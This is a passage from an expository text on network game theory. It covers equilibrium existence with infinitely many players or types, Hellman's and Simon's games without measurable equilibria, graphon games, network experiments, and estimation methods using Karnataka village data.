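If everyone in a connected network has finitely many neighbours and actions, we can number the players starting with any player, followed by that player's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. For each n, if the first n players choose freely and everyone else plays some fixed action, the game is finite, so it has an equilibrium.

These equilibria may keep changing as n grows, but player 1's probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so they converge along some subsequence of the games. That subsequence contains another along which player 2's probabilities converge too, which contains one for player 3, and so on. If we take the first game from the first subsequence, the second from the second and so on, every player's strategy converges. The limit is an equilibrium. Any action that player i uses in the limit is also used in all sufficiently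 late games, so it is a best reply in those games. Since i's expected payoff depends continuously on the strategies of finitely many neighbours, the action is also a best reply in the limit.

*Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria* (Simon, 2003) uses a similar argument for private information, treating each type as a separate player. The argument works for any finite or infinite list of types if payoffs are bounded and only finitely many types meet in any one situation. The types do not need a common prior.

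The action we impose on the outsiders can affect the result even though they are infinitely far away in the limit. In the strike game on an endless line, with no bias and βJ = 0.75, the equilibrium has an average of 0.86 everywhere if the outsiders always strike and −0.86 if they always work.

Bezalel Peleg proved a more general theorem in 1969, which allows any number of players as long as each has finitely many actions and payoffs are continuous in a suitable sense. Continuity always holds when a player has finitely many neighbours. *symmetry equilibria and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* notes that Peleg also found a game without an equilibrium when payoffs are discontinuous. In one such game, everyone wants to act if only finitely many people act, and wants to do nothing if infinitely many act. When people choose independently, the probability that infinitely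 many act is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, everyone wants to act, and if it is 1, nobody does, so there is no equilibrium.

### When a continuum of types has no equilibrium

A continuum of types cannot be listed, so choosing subsequences step by step no longer works. Equilibrium strategies must also be measurable, which roughly means that the probability that a randomly drawn type takes each action is well defined. Otherwise, a player's expected payoff before learning their type is undefined.

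Simon's 2003 example was the first game with private information and no measurable equilibrium. In *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, Hellman (2014) found a simpler game without even an approximate equilibrium. The version here comes from Hellman's 2012 working paper of the same title.

The types come in generations 1, 2, 3 and so on. A type in generation n has an infinite sequence of fair coin flips $(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$, each +1 or −1. It cares about only one other type, the one in generation n + 1 with the sequence $(x_1, x_2, \dots)$. Its payoffs are:

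| First flip | Own action | Next type plays U | Next type plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | U | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | D | 1 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the next type plays U. A type whose first flip is +1 prefers U if q is above 0.3, and a type whose first flip is −1 prefers U if q is below 0.7.

Almost no type can mix in a measurable equilibrium. A type mixes only if q, the probability that the next type plays U, is exactly 0.3 or 0.7, so the next type must be mixing too. Two types share each next type, one with a first flip of +1 and one with −1, and they need different values of q to mix, so at most one of them does. The share of types that mix in generation n is therefore at most half the share in generation n + 1, a quarter of the share in generation n + 2, and so on, so it must be zero.

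Now code U as +1 and D as −1. If the next type's action is certain, a type with a first flip of +1 matches it and a type with −1 does the opposite. A type's action therefore equals

$$x_0\,x_1 \cdots x_k \times (\text{the action of the type } k+1 \text{ generations later})$$

For every k, someone who knows only the first k flips, $x_0$ to $x_{k-1}$, can't predict the type's action better than chance, because the unknown flip $x_k$ reverses the action half the time. But if a strategy is measurable, enough of the initial flips predict the action with nearly perfect accuracy, so no measurable equilibrium exists.

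The argument still holds if types can make small mistakes. Even a type that may lose up to 0.01 must choose one action with probability at least 0.9 unless q is within 0.1 of its threshold, and q cannot be that close to both thresholds. Hellman also notes that the example still works after small changes in payoffs and beliefs.

Two players are enough to create all these types, with one playing the odd generations and the other the even ones. Nature draws the flips and the generation, which is n with probability $1/2^n$. A player of type $(n; y)$ assigns probability 1/3 to being in generation n with the sequence y, and 1/3 to each of the two situations in generation n − 1 where one more flip precedes y. The player's action affects their own payoff only in the first situation, where the opponent is the next type. Tripling the payoffs offsets the probability of 1/3. The idea comes from Yehuda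 Levy's game about overlapping generations, in which people act when young and their payoff also depends on what the next generation does.

Each type is connected, directly or through others, to only countably many types, which together form a group. An equilibrium within one group is easy to find, because choosing an action for any type determines all the others through the rule of matching or doing the opposite. Each group therefore has two solutions, one the reverse of the other. The difficulty is choosing between them in uncountably many groups at once. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a selection exists, but no selection is measurable. Simon therefore regards the existence of equilibria in his game as partly a philosophical question, since someone who rejects the axiom can deny that they exist.

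### Simon's three players

In Simon's game, Nature flips a coin for every integer position, and the coin at position 0 affects the payoffs. Player One cannot tell the resulting sequence from its mirror image around position 0, and Players Two and Three cannot tell it from its mirror image around the point midway between positions 0 and 1. Each player considers their two possible sequences equally likely. One reflection followed by the other shifts the sequence by one place, so the types form an endless line that alternates between Player One and the other two players.

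The payoffs are a variation on matching pennies. Players Two and Three want to match One, who wants to differ from them. Two slightly prefers to play left and Three slightly prefers to play right, and the coin matters to One only if both play the side they prefer. When everyone has reason to mix, a single number φ describes how Two and Three behave in a given situation. One is willing to mix only if the values of φ in the two situations One considers possible add up to 1 or −1, depending on the coin.

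Over two steps along the line, φ therefore rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, depending on two coin flips. This is a random walk, and in the long run a random walk spends almost all its time outside any fixed range. If φ were measurable, it would lie within some fixed range with probability at least 90 per cent. Shifting the sequence doesn't change any probabilities, so φ would also lie in that range at 90 per cent or more of the positions on almost every line. A random walk doesn't do this, so φ is not measurable.

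Some equilibria on a single line avoid the random walk because players use pure strategies in an alternating pattern. Using these equilibria on every line would require a measurable rule for choosing which positions count as even, and no such rule exists. Patterns that break off at one or two positions also fail, because they would single out a few positions on an infinite line where all positions are equally likely.

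Simon's example is weaker than Hellman's in one respect. Hellman reports that Simon told him the three-player game does have approximate equilibria.

"Approximate" also has two meanings. Hellman's result requires every type to be close to a best reply. If players need only do well on average over their types, his game has a measurable approximate equilibrium in which all types beyond generation 10 play U and the earlier types reply optimally. Nature draws a generation beyond 10 with probability less than 1/1000, so the average loss is tiny. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, constructed a three-player game that has no measurable approximate equilibrium, and Hellman and Levy (2019), in *Measurable Selection for Purely Atomic Games*, report that it has none even when players need only do well on average. They add that it is a short step from such examples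 to a game with no equilibrium at all, measurable or not.

### Conditions on information that restore existence

Long before these examples, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985) that a mixed equilibrium exists for a large class of games with a continuum of types. Their main condition on information is absolute continuity, which Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean state in terms of the common prior in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games* (2018). Any set of type combinations that would have probability zero if each player's type were drawn independently must also have probability zero under the actual prior.

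Fixed-point arguments need continuous payoffs, but payoffs can be discontinuous when players see the same information. For example, Ann and Bob both see the same number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each strikes if the kth binary digit of t is 1. They always agree. As k grows, the digit switches faster as t changes, so each strategy approaches striking half the time regardless of t. But two people who each strike half the time, independently, agree only half the time, so payoffs that depend on agreement jump in the limit. If Ann and Bob saw independent numbers, they would agree half the time for every k, and there would be no jump.

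Independent types satisfy the condition, and so do correlated types with a joint density, such as two noisy measurements of the same cost. The condition always holds with finitely many types. It fails in Hellman's game because the two players' sequences agree except for a flip at the start, and such agreement would have probability zero if the sequences were drawn independently. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean keep the condition on information but relax the one on payoffs, which lets them cover auctions and price competition, where a slightly higher bid or lower price can change a payoff abruptly.

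Hellman and Levy give a different condition for games where types or players fall into countable webs. A measurable equilibrium exists if some measurable function gives all members of a web the same label and different webs different labels. Such a function always exists when the webs are finite. It also exists if players sit at every point of an infinite line and are linked when they are exactly 1 apart, because the fractional part of a player's position can serve as the label. If players instead sit on a circle and each is linked to the players an irrational fraction of a turn away, every web spreads densely around the circle and no such function exists. The theorem also covers networks with a continuum of players, each with countably many neighbours and continuous payoffs. When there is a continuum of types, none of the games it covers have absolutely continuous information.

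Labels are sufficient but not necessary for a measurable equilibrium. If every player on the circle wants to differ from the next player in one direction, there is no measurable pure equilibrium, but there is a measurable mixed equilibrium in which everyone chooses each action half the time. With Hellman's thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, players cannot all mix with the same probability, because no single probability makes both kinds of type indifferent.

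Adding private shocks, which purifies mixed equilibria in finite games, does not always produce a measurable equilibrium here. Suppose each type in Hellman's game receives independent logistic shocks with parameter β. If β is at least 28, following the shocks lowers a type's payoff in the original game by at most 0.01 on average. A measurable equilibrium with shocks would therefore be a measurable approximate equilibrium of the original game, which has none. If β is below 4, a change in the next type's probability produces a smaller change in a type's own probability. Repeated best responses then converge from any measurable strategy to a single equilibrium, which is also measurable.

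### Weak interaction on an endless line

Most positive results for infinite networks rely on the same shrinking of differences. *Rational expectations equilibria of economies with local interactions* (Bisin, Horst and Özgür, 2006) studies players on an endless line, where each cares about the next player's action. Types are independent, and each player sees their own type and the types of the next N players. When N is finite, information is incomplete, because the next player sees the type of one player further along the line.

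Let α measure how sharply a player's payoff curves in their own action, and let L(θ) bound how much a unit change in the next player's action shifts the marginal payoff of a player of type θ. Their condition is

$$E[L(\theta)] < \alpha$$

The condition E[L(θ)] < α limits only the average strength of influence, so some types may respond more than one for one. When players see all the types ahead, the gap between two candidate symmetric equilibria at player 1 is at most L(θ₁)/α times the gap at player 2. Because the gap at player 2 does not depend on player 1's type, the expected gap at player 1 is at most E[L(θ)]/α times the expected gap at player 2. Symmetry makes the expected gap the same at every position, and this factor is below one, so the expected gap must be zero. Bisin and colleagues prove uniqueness of the symmetric equilibrium for this case and give similar conditions for incomplete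 information.

They also find that incomplete information weakens the social multiplier, the amount by which interaction amplifies individual differences. In a simple case with best reply $x_i = \theta_i + \tfrac12E_i[x_{i+1}]$, suppose all players in one stretch of the line have types one unit above average. Players far from the end of the stretch raise their actions by 2 if they see all the types ahead, but by only 1.5 if they see just the next one, because they expect the types beyond it to be average.

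Assuming that influence runs one way excludes friends who affect each other. Xu allows influence in both directions in games with private shocks. He shows that when interaction is weak enough for a unique equilibrium, the dependence between two players' choices falls exponentially with the number of links between them. This dependence comes from publicly known characteristics rather than from players reacting to actual choices, as workers do on the ring where they see one another.

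Xu uses this result to replace one huge game with many small ones. To approximate player i's strategy, he keeps only the players within h links of i and solves the game among them. In the strike game, the h needed depends on c, which is β|J| times the largest degree and is assumed to be below 1. Two different guesses about the workers outside the group can change i's average by at most $2c^{h+1}$, because each link between those workers and i multiplies the difference by at most c.

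With c = 0.8, including only workers within 23 links is enough to bring the error below 0.01, regardless of the network's size. On a ring this means solving a game among 47 workers, and on a square grid among 1,105. But in a network without loops where everyone has four neighbours, nearly 200 billion workers lie within 23 links. A local approximation is therefore practical only if c is small or neighbourhoods grow slowly.

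### Sparse networks and what a random player sees

*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* proves similar results for games where players choose once or repeatedly over time, on any finite or countably infinite network with finite degrees. Payoffs must be strongly concave in a player's own action, and players must influence each other weakly enough that best replies shrink differences between strategy profiles. There is then exactly one equilibrium. If each player uses their strategy from the game restricted to players within a given radius of them, these strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, with an error that falls exponentially as the radius grows. Given the equilibrium choices of the players surrounding a group, we can recover the group's own choices exactly by repeating best replies within it.

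The paper uses local weak convergence to relate finite networks to infinite ones. A player's k-neighborhood is everything within k links of that player. If, for every k, the probabilities of the possible k-neighborhoods of a randomly chosen player approach limits as the network grows, the network converges to a random infinite network seen from a random player. A growing ring converges to the infinite line, and so does a growing path, because a random player is rarely near an end. The equilibria also converge under the condition of weak influence.

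The obvious infinite network is not always the right limit of a large finite one. In a company where each manager supervises two people down to the lowest level, about half the staff are at the bottom and have only one neighbour, their manager, however large the company is. An endless hierarchy in which everybody has a boss and two subordinates would therefore poorly represent a typical employee's position.

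If influence is not weak, equilibria need not converge even when the networks do. For example, in the strike game on growing rings with βJ = 0.75, choosing the high equilibrium on every even ring and the low one on every odd ring makes the averages alternate between 0.86 and −0.86.

### Dense networks and graphons

In a dense network each player is linked to a sizeable share of all the others. The usual limit is a graphon, a function W(u, v) that gives the probability of a link between players at positions u and v, both between 0 and 1. To sample a network from it, Nature draws N positions at random and then draws each link with the given probability. In the limiting game there is a player at every position, and the player at u responds to the aggregate

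$$z(u) = \int_0^1 W(u,v)\,s(v)\,dv$$

where s(v) is the action at position v. In the finite game, the aggregate is the sum of the neighbours' actions divided by N.

An example from *Graphon games*, by Parise and Ozdaglar, has two communities. A quarter of the players are red and the rest blue, and links form with probability 0.8 within a community and 0.1 across. Each player's best reply is $1 + 0.8z$. The equilibrium of the graphon game then solves

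$$s_r = 1 + 0.16s_r + 0.06s_b, \qquad s_b = 1 + 0.02s_r + 0.48s_b$$

so red players choose 1.33 and blue players 1.97. In sampled networks of 16 players, efforts vary a good deal within each community. With 250 players, the paper's simulations show them close to just two values. More generally, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium of a sampled network is close to that of the graphon game with high probability, and give a bound on the distance that depends on N.

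These sampled players know their network. If they instead know only W and their own position, the graphon equilibrium is an approximate symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is exact in the linear-quadratic case, where only the expected aggregate matters. With other payoffs, the aggregate's spread can also matter, but the spread shrinks as the population grows. For a blue player in the example, the aggregate has a mean of 1.22 and a standard deviation of about 0.24 with 16 players, 0.06 with 250 and 0.01 with 10,000.

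Parise and Ozdaglar's existence theorem requires payoffs that are differentiable and strictly concave in a player's own action. *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (Otsuka, 2025) proves existence assuming only continuity and quasi-concavity (roughly, a payoff with a single peak or plateau), the same conditions as for finite networks. Action sets must be convex and suitably bounded, but an action may be infinite-dimensional, such as a plan for every moment of a day.

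A continuum of players causes no trouble here, although a continuum of types does in Hellman's game, because no single neighbour matters. Suppose the players in a graphon game strike according to the kth binary digit of their position. As k grows, the choices alternate ever faster, but the average over a player's continuum of neighbours approaches what it would be if everybody struck half the time. Payoffs therefore don't jump in the limit the way Ann's and Bob's did.

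Otsuka also shows that if networks converge to a graphon game and their approximate equilibria converge, the limit is an equilibrium of the graphon game. Conversely, for every sequence of networks that converges to the game, each equilibrium of the game is the limit of approximate equilibria of those networks. Rokade and Parise had earlier proved the first result with probability 1 for randomly sampled networks, and the second for at least one sequence of them.

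Graphons give no information about the structure of sparse networks. A ring of 10,000 players has only 0.02 per cent of the possible links, and this share tends to zero as the ring grows, so the limiting W is zero everywhere. The same is true of a growing collection of separate triangles or isolated pairs. Yet in the strike game with neighbours who want to differ, the equilibrium is unique up to β|J| = 1 on the triangles, but only up to β|J| = 1/2 on a ring with an even number of players.

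Local weak convergence has the opposite limitation. It describes a player's surroundings link by link, but in a dense network the number of neighbours grows without limit as the population grows. Averaging over neighbours can replace this description in dense networks, but not in sparse ones. If 10,000 players form each link with probability 0.4, nearly everyone has between 3,850 and 4,150 neighbours, so the average link probability describes their positions well. If they instead have four neighbours on average, about 2 per cent have none and another 2 per cent have more than eight. A player's behaviour then depends on the particular people they are linked to, however large the population becomes.

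## Evidence from experiments, surveys and estimation

Most of the models so far assume that people correctly predict their neighbours' strategies. Economists have tested such models by paying people to play network games in a laboratory. They have also asked villagers what they know about one another's links, and fitted equilibrium models to choices people made outside the laboratory.

### A laboratory game with hidden links

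In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) tested the predictions of Galeotti and colleagues for players who know only how many neighbours they have. Their 580 participants, all in Innsbruck, each played 40 paid rounds. In the first experiment, five players occupied positions A to E on one of three networks. The first network was a path from A to E. The second, the triangle network, added a link between B and D, so that B, C and D were all linked. The third was the triangle network without the link between C and D.

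Some participants played the book game with a cost of one half. A player got 100 points if they or a neighbour acted, and acting cost 50 points. Others played a game in which actions were complements. A player who didn't act got 50 points, and a player who acted got 33.33 points for each neighbour who also acted, so acting gave more points than not acting only if at least two neighbours acted.

Participants in some sessions saw the network and their position on it. In others they knew only their number of neighbours and the probability of each network. The triangle network had a probability of 20 or 80 per cent, and the other two split the remainder equally. Each version of the game had 40 participants in four pools of ten. Every round, the computer formed new groups of five within each pool, and at the end of the round it told participants how many of their neighbours had acted.

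When the network is hidden, theory predicts that in the book game people with one neighbour act and people with three don't. The prediction for people with two neighbours depends on the chance of the triangle network. If that chance is 20 per cent, two thirds of the time they have a neighbour with only one link, who will act, so they should not act. If it is 80 per cent, they have such a neighbour only a quarter of the time, so they should act.

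| Chance of the triangle network | Neighbours | Prediction | Share who followed it | Points gained by following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | Act | 95% | 35 |
| 20% | 2 | Wait | 72% | 25 |
| 20% | 3 | Wait | 99% | 48 |
| 80% | 1 | Act | 93% | 33 |
| 80% | 2 | Act | 60% | 6 |
| 80% | 3 | Wait | 90% | 48 |

The last column is the average gain over the other action, calculated from how often the other participants actually acted. People departed from the prediction most often when they had little to lose, as in a quantal response equilibrium. But a single β does not fit every row. With a 20 per cent chance of the triangle network, a β that fits the people with one or three neighbours implies that about 90 per cent of those with two would wait, but only 72 per cent did.

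### Which equilibrium people reached

When participants could see the network, the book game had at least three pure equilibria on each of the three networks. On all three, participants settled on the equilibrium in which A, C and E act. The share of groups that matched it exactly rose from 37 per cent in the first 20 rounds to 68 per cent in the last 20.

This equilibrium is inefficient because three people pay for a book when two would be enough, so the five players earn 350 points in total instead of 400. Charness and colleagues suggest that people accept the loss because the outcome is safer. If one of the three active players mistakenly doesn't buy a book, usually only that player loses. If B and E are the only active players on the triangle network and B makes that mistake, A and C are left without a book too.

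When actions are complements, B, C and D on a visible triangle network each earn 67 points if all three act and 50 if none does. If each of the other two acts with probability a, acting earns more on average than not acting when the expected number of others who act, 2a, is above 1.5, so a must exceed 75 per cent. The paper's figure is 81.6 per cent, which does not fit its payoffs. In the last ten rounds, B, C and D acted about 85 per cent of the time in three of the four pools and 11 per cent of the time in the fourth, as we would expect if 75 per cent is a tipping point.

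The same calculation helps to explain the games with hidden positions. Two further experiments, both with complements, added links. One gave each five-player network an extra link, and the other put 20 people on a known network without telling them their positions on it. In the table, "needed" is the probability with which neighbours who have at least two links must act for a player to break even by acting. Neighbours with one link never gain by acting.

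| Game | Needed, for people with 2 / 3 neighbours | Active, people with 2 / 3 neighbours | Did activity last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five players, triangle network 80% likely | 86% / 77% | 31% / 51% | No |
| Five players, triangle network 95% likely | 78% / 75% | 68% / 76% | In half the pools |
| Extra link, densest network 20% likely | 81% / 58% | 72% / 95% | In half the pools |
| Extra link, densest network 80% likely | 78% / 57% | 79% / 96% | Yes |
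| 20 players, 20 links | 90% / 86% | 25% / 61% | In one session of three |
| 20 players, 27 links, no triangles | 75% / 53% | 88% / 100% | Yes |
| 20 players, 27 links, some triangles | 75% / 53% | 93% / 100% | Yes |

In all seven games, "nobody acts" and "everyone with at least two neighbours acts" are both equilibria, so the theory alone does not predict which one people will reach. Activity lasted in games where acting was still worthwhile for people with three neighbours even if almost half of their better-connected neighbours stayed inactive. Seven extra links among 20 players were enough to make this difference.

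### Clustering and small doubts

Charness and colleagues also conclude that clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other, helps people coordinate on the efficient equilibrium. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the number of links. The two 20-player networks with 27 links have the same degrees but different clustering, and the difference in activity between them is not statistically significant. Activity was so high on both networks that a large difference was hardly possible.

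In five-player games with a visible network, players who could gain by acting did so 71 per cent of the time when they formed a triangle and 64 per cent when they formed a square. The triangle had the higher rate in all four pools, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. But three players must act together in a triangle and four in a square, so group size could also explain the difference.

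An earlier experiment by Siegfried Berninghaus, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser, which Charness and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. Its two large networks each had 16 players with four neighbours apiece. Players coordinated on the efficient action more often on a circle, where two neighbours had other neighbours in common, than on a grid, where they had none in common.

Another conclusion is that even slight doubt about the network can undermine coordination. When the triangle network was 95 per cent likely, people with two or three neighbours were about as active halfway through as those who could see the network. By the last round, their estimated activity had fallen to about 40 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent on the visible network. But this comparison rests on four pools in each condition, and activity collapsed in two of the pools with doubt and one of those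 without it. The statistical model probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats participants as independent although members of a pool influence one another. Activity also lasted in several games with much more doubt about the network.

### What the experiments leave untested

The laboratory results support the prediction that people act or wait depending on whether their degree is above or below a threshold. They also support the predicted effect of more links on people with two neighbours in the book game. But they do not show whether people mix as the theory requires, because every game in the study has a pure equilibrium and Charness and colleagues did not consider the mixed ones. A better test would be a book game in which everyone has three friends and the same cost, since its only symmetric equilibrium is mixed.

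The common prior holds by design, because the experimenters tell everyone the probability of each network. Participants also have 40 rounds to learn how others behave, so their expectations could become accurate through experience, without the reasoning about types that the theory describes.

Everyone in these games has the same payoffs, so the only private information is a player's position. Currarini, Feri and colleagues (2023), in *Transmission and use of information in network games*, instead gave participants signals about their payoffs, and neighbours automatically saw each other's signals. They compared how people used the signals when actions were substitutes, complements or neither, and let participants change the network before playing. Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, kept the links uncertain. Their games had some equilibria in which everyone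 takes the same action and others in which actions depend on the number of links, so they could study whether the network affects which kind of equilibrium people reach.

### What villagers know about one another's links

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the probability of each network. *Seeing the forest for the trees* measured what people know about the links around them in 75 villages in Karnataka, India. In 2012 the researchers had interviewed 89 per cent of the villages' more than 16,500 households, asking whom they visited, borrowed from and prayed with, among other questions. Since either household could report a link, the interviews covered about 99 per cent of all pairs of households.

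In a 2015 survey, 4,554 villagers were each asked about five pairs of other people, chosen at different network distances from the respondent. For each pair, the respondent said whether the two socialised, whether they lent each other money and whether they gave each other advice, and could also answer "Don't know".

Respondents chose "don't know" 46 per cent of the time, mostly because they didn't know at least one of the two people. When they did give an answer, it was right only 37 per cent of the time. If we count "don't know" as wrong, 20 per cent of all answers were right. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 66 per cent of the time, so the respondents clearly saw too many links. For pairs without a link, only 7 per cent of all answers were right. (The paper gives 57 per cent for linked pairs, but about 45 per cent would fit its overall average.)

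For each additional step between the respondent and a linked pair, the probability of a correct answer fell by 10.9 percentage points and the probability of "don't know" rose by 14.8 points. Caste, wealth and geography explained little of this. Distance mainly affected whether people had an opinion. Among those who gave an answer, accuracy fell by only about two points per step, and when the researchers compare answers by the same respondent, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no decline.

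Some answers may have been wrong only because the network had changed since 2012, but three years of change would hardly explain why so many respondents had no answer. The survey is strong evidence against the assumption that everyone knows the whole network.

The survey is less informative about Bayes-Nash equilibrium with incomplete information, which requires only that people assign sensible probabilities to links they can't see. The researchers did not ask for probabilities, so a villager who thinks a link 51 per cent likely and one who is certain of it would both answer "yes", and a rational villager could answer "don't know". The excess of "yes" answers does suggest that many people's probabilities are too high.

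### Predicted effort with full and local knowledge

The same paper asks how much this ignorance matters in the linear-quadratic game of effort. Let $g_{ij}$ be the strength of j's influence on i. Nature draws every strength independently, and player i sees only the strengths of the influences on i. If G is the matrix of strengths and b the list of returns, the efforts are

$$x^{\text{full}} = (I-\lambda G)^{-1}b, \qquad x^{\text{local}} = b + \lambda G\,(I-\lambda E[G])^{-1}b$$

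With local knowledge, players use the actual strengths of their own links and average strengths for all other links. The paper proves that every player's average effort is then lower than it would be with full knowledge.

The difference comes from walks that use the same link more than once. If a link exists with probability 1/2, a walk that crosses it twice is also possible with probability 1/2. Players with local knowledge in effect treat the two crossings as separate links and give the walk a probability of 1/4, so they expect too little feedback.

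Suppose two players each have a return of 1, the strength of influence is λ = 0.5, and each player influences the other with probability 1/2, independently. With full knowledge, a player who is influenced by the other chooses 2 if the influence is mutual and 1.5 if it is not. With local knowledge, that player chooses 1.67 in both cases. Including the cases without influence, average effort is 1.375 with full knowledge and 1.333 with local knowledge, a difference of 3 per cent. At λ = 0.2 the difference is only about 0.1 per cent. The direction of the effect is certain in this model, but its size depends heavily on λ.

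The theorem concerns the average over all networks Nature might draw, so local knowledge can still raise effort on a particular network. In the example, a player under one-way influence chooses an effort of 1.67 instead of 1.5.

Such differences also affect estimates. A researcher who saw an average effort of 1.333 in this example and assumed full knowledge would estimate λ at 0.46 instead of 0.5.

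### Estimating payoffs from choices

To estimate a game like the strike, an economist needs to know what workers expected of one another, but usually sees only what they did. The standard solution is to assume that workers' expectations match their neighbours' actual average choices, and to use estimates of those averages in place of the expectations. With logistic choice, $\text{artanh}(m_i)$, where $m_i$ is worker $i$'s average choice, then equals βH plus βJ times the sum of the neighbours' averages.

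The economist can therefore first estimate each worker's average choice from the choices of similar workers with similar neighbours, then find the values of βH and βJ that make the observed choices most likely, given those estimates. The economist can't estimate β separately, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling both H and J.

The method works only if neighbours' averages differ between workers. Suppose every worker on a ring averages 0.86. A coupling of βJ = 0.75 with no bias would explain this, but so would a bias of βH = 1.29 with no influence. On a star of ten workers where the organiser averages 0.81 and the others 0.31, the organiser and the others give two different equations, whose only solution is βJ = 0.4 with no bias.

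Estimation can still work when there are several equilibria, because the first step measures the averages in whichever equilibrium the workers are in. But it requires similar workers in similar positions to behave alike. They don't in the equilibrium with two islands on a ring of ten, so pooling them would give everyone an average of zero and hide the influence completely.

If there is only one large network, behaviour in distant parts of it must also be nearly independent. Otherwise thousands of workers may provide little more information than one. Xu's condition for a unique equilibrium guarantees this near-independence.

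### Choosing a policy when there are several equilibria

Predicting the effects of a policy is harder, because the policy might move people to a different equilibrium. In *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, Wang (2024) considers a planner who can inform only a limited number of households about a new product. To guard against this problem, Wang looks for the choice of households that maximizes take-up in the equilibrium with the lowest take-up.

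Under complements, repeatedly applying the equilibrium equation leads to the lowest equilibrium when starting from a take-up probability of zero, and to the highest when starting from one. The method chooses households one at a time, each time adding the one that raises the lowest equilibrium most. This does not always find the best set, but Wang proves a lower bound on how well it does.

Wang applied the method to data on a microfinance programme in 43 villages in Karnataka. The lender had told selected villagers, often teachers, shopkeepers and leaders of self-help groups, about its loans. The estimates showed complements in 16 villages. In four of these, the model has more than one equilibrium given the villagers the lender chose to inform. In one of these four, predicted take-up is between 17 and 23 per cent, and actual take-up was 18 per cent.

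Wang's selection raises predicted take-up in the lowest equilibrium in all 16 villages. The increase ranges from 20 to 270 per cent and averages 116 per cent. In the first village on Wang's list, predicted take-up rises from 25 to 41 per cent.

These gains are predictions of the model, since nobody has tried the new selection. In one village, the model predicts a take-up of 48 per cent under the lender's selection, but only 19 per cent of households joined. The lender didn't choose at random whom to inform. If shopkeepers are more or less interested in loans than others for reasons missing from the data, the estimates will include this difference in the effect of the information shopkeepers received. Keeping only the villages where the estimates show complements may also select some where the estimated influence is too high by chance.

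A further difficulty is that the model treats households' decisions as simultaneous. The programme began in 2007, and the researchers finished recording who had joined in early 2011, so households had years to see what their neighbours did. If later households reacted to earlier ones, a process in which people see and revise choices may describe the villages better, and it can lead to a quite different long-run outcome.

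Wang also assumes that all households know the whole network and one another's characteristics, and that only the shocks are private. The survey in *Seeing the forest for the trees*, from the same research programme in Karnataka, suggests that this assumption is far from true. Households might still learn from experience how often their neighbours take loans, but they would need to know more than that to predict how their neighbours would respond to a new policy.

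### Estimation without equilibrium

Canen, Schwartz and Song (2019), in *Estimating Local Interactions Among Many Agents Who Observe Their Neighbors*, drop the assumption that expectations are consistent. In their model, players choose amounts and care about the average of their neighbours' actions. Each player sees some of what drives the neighbours' choices, including factors the researcher can't see.

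In an equilibrium of this game, information passes from neighbour to neighbour, so one player's type can affect everyone's action. Each player would need correct beliefs about who sees what throughout the network. A researcher would also need data on all the players, but most data sets cover only some of them.

Canen and colleagues replace equilibrium with a rule of thumb they call belief projection. If Ann thinks Bob matters more than Carol, she assumes that her neighbours think so too. Her best reply then follows a simple formula that depends only on people near her and gives more weight to those who affect many of her neighbours. Her own type has a larger effect on her action when influence is strong, because her neighbours respond to her type and she responds to them.

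If the network consists of separate groups whose members are all linked to each other, this rule gives the same actions as equilibrium. On other networks, the actions approach those of an equilibrium as players reason further and see more. Outside these two cases, the rule is not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because players base their expectations on their own view of who matters rather than on what their neighbours actually do.

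The model can also be used to test what people know about each other. If neighbours' actions are still correlated after the researcher has accounted for all the observed characteristics, then in this model neighbours see something about one another that the researcher doesn't. Wang's model rules out such correlation because its shocks are private and independent. In practice, the correlation could also arise because neighbours have similar tastes or saw one another's choices before making their own.

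The paper applies the method to municipalities deciding how much state presence to provide. The researchers don't need data on every municipality or a precise account of how the sample was drawn, but their estimates of influence depend on whether officials form beliefs in the way the method assumes.

### What choices reveal about expectations

A participant on the visible triangle network may choose not to act because they expect the other two to act less than 75 per cent of the time, or because they expect a higher rate, such as 80 per cent, but do not want to take the risk. Charness and colleagues measured attitudes to risk and found that they had almost no effect on choices, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

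In equilibrium, players' expectations are consistent with how others behave, and each player's choice is a best reply to those expectations. An experiment could test these conditions separately by asking participants before each round how likely the others are to choose a given action. Researchers could then compare the stated probability with what the others did to test the first condition, and with the participant's own choice to test the second.

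Without such answers, an economist can mistake a wrong expectation for weak influence. Suppose workers on part of a ring have neighbours whose average choice is 0.86, but they expect only 0.43. With no bias, they strike as often as workers who expect 0.86 and have half the coupling. An economist who assumed their expectations were correct would therefore estimate J at half its true value.
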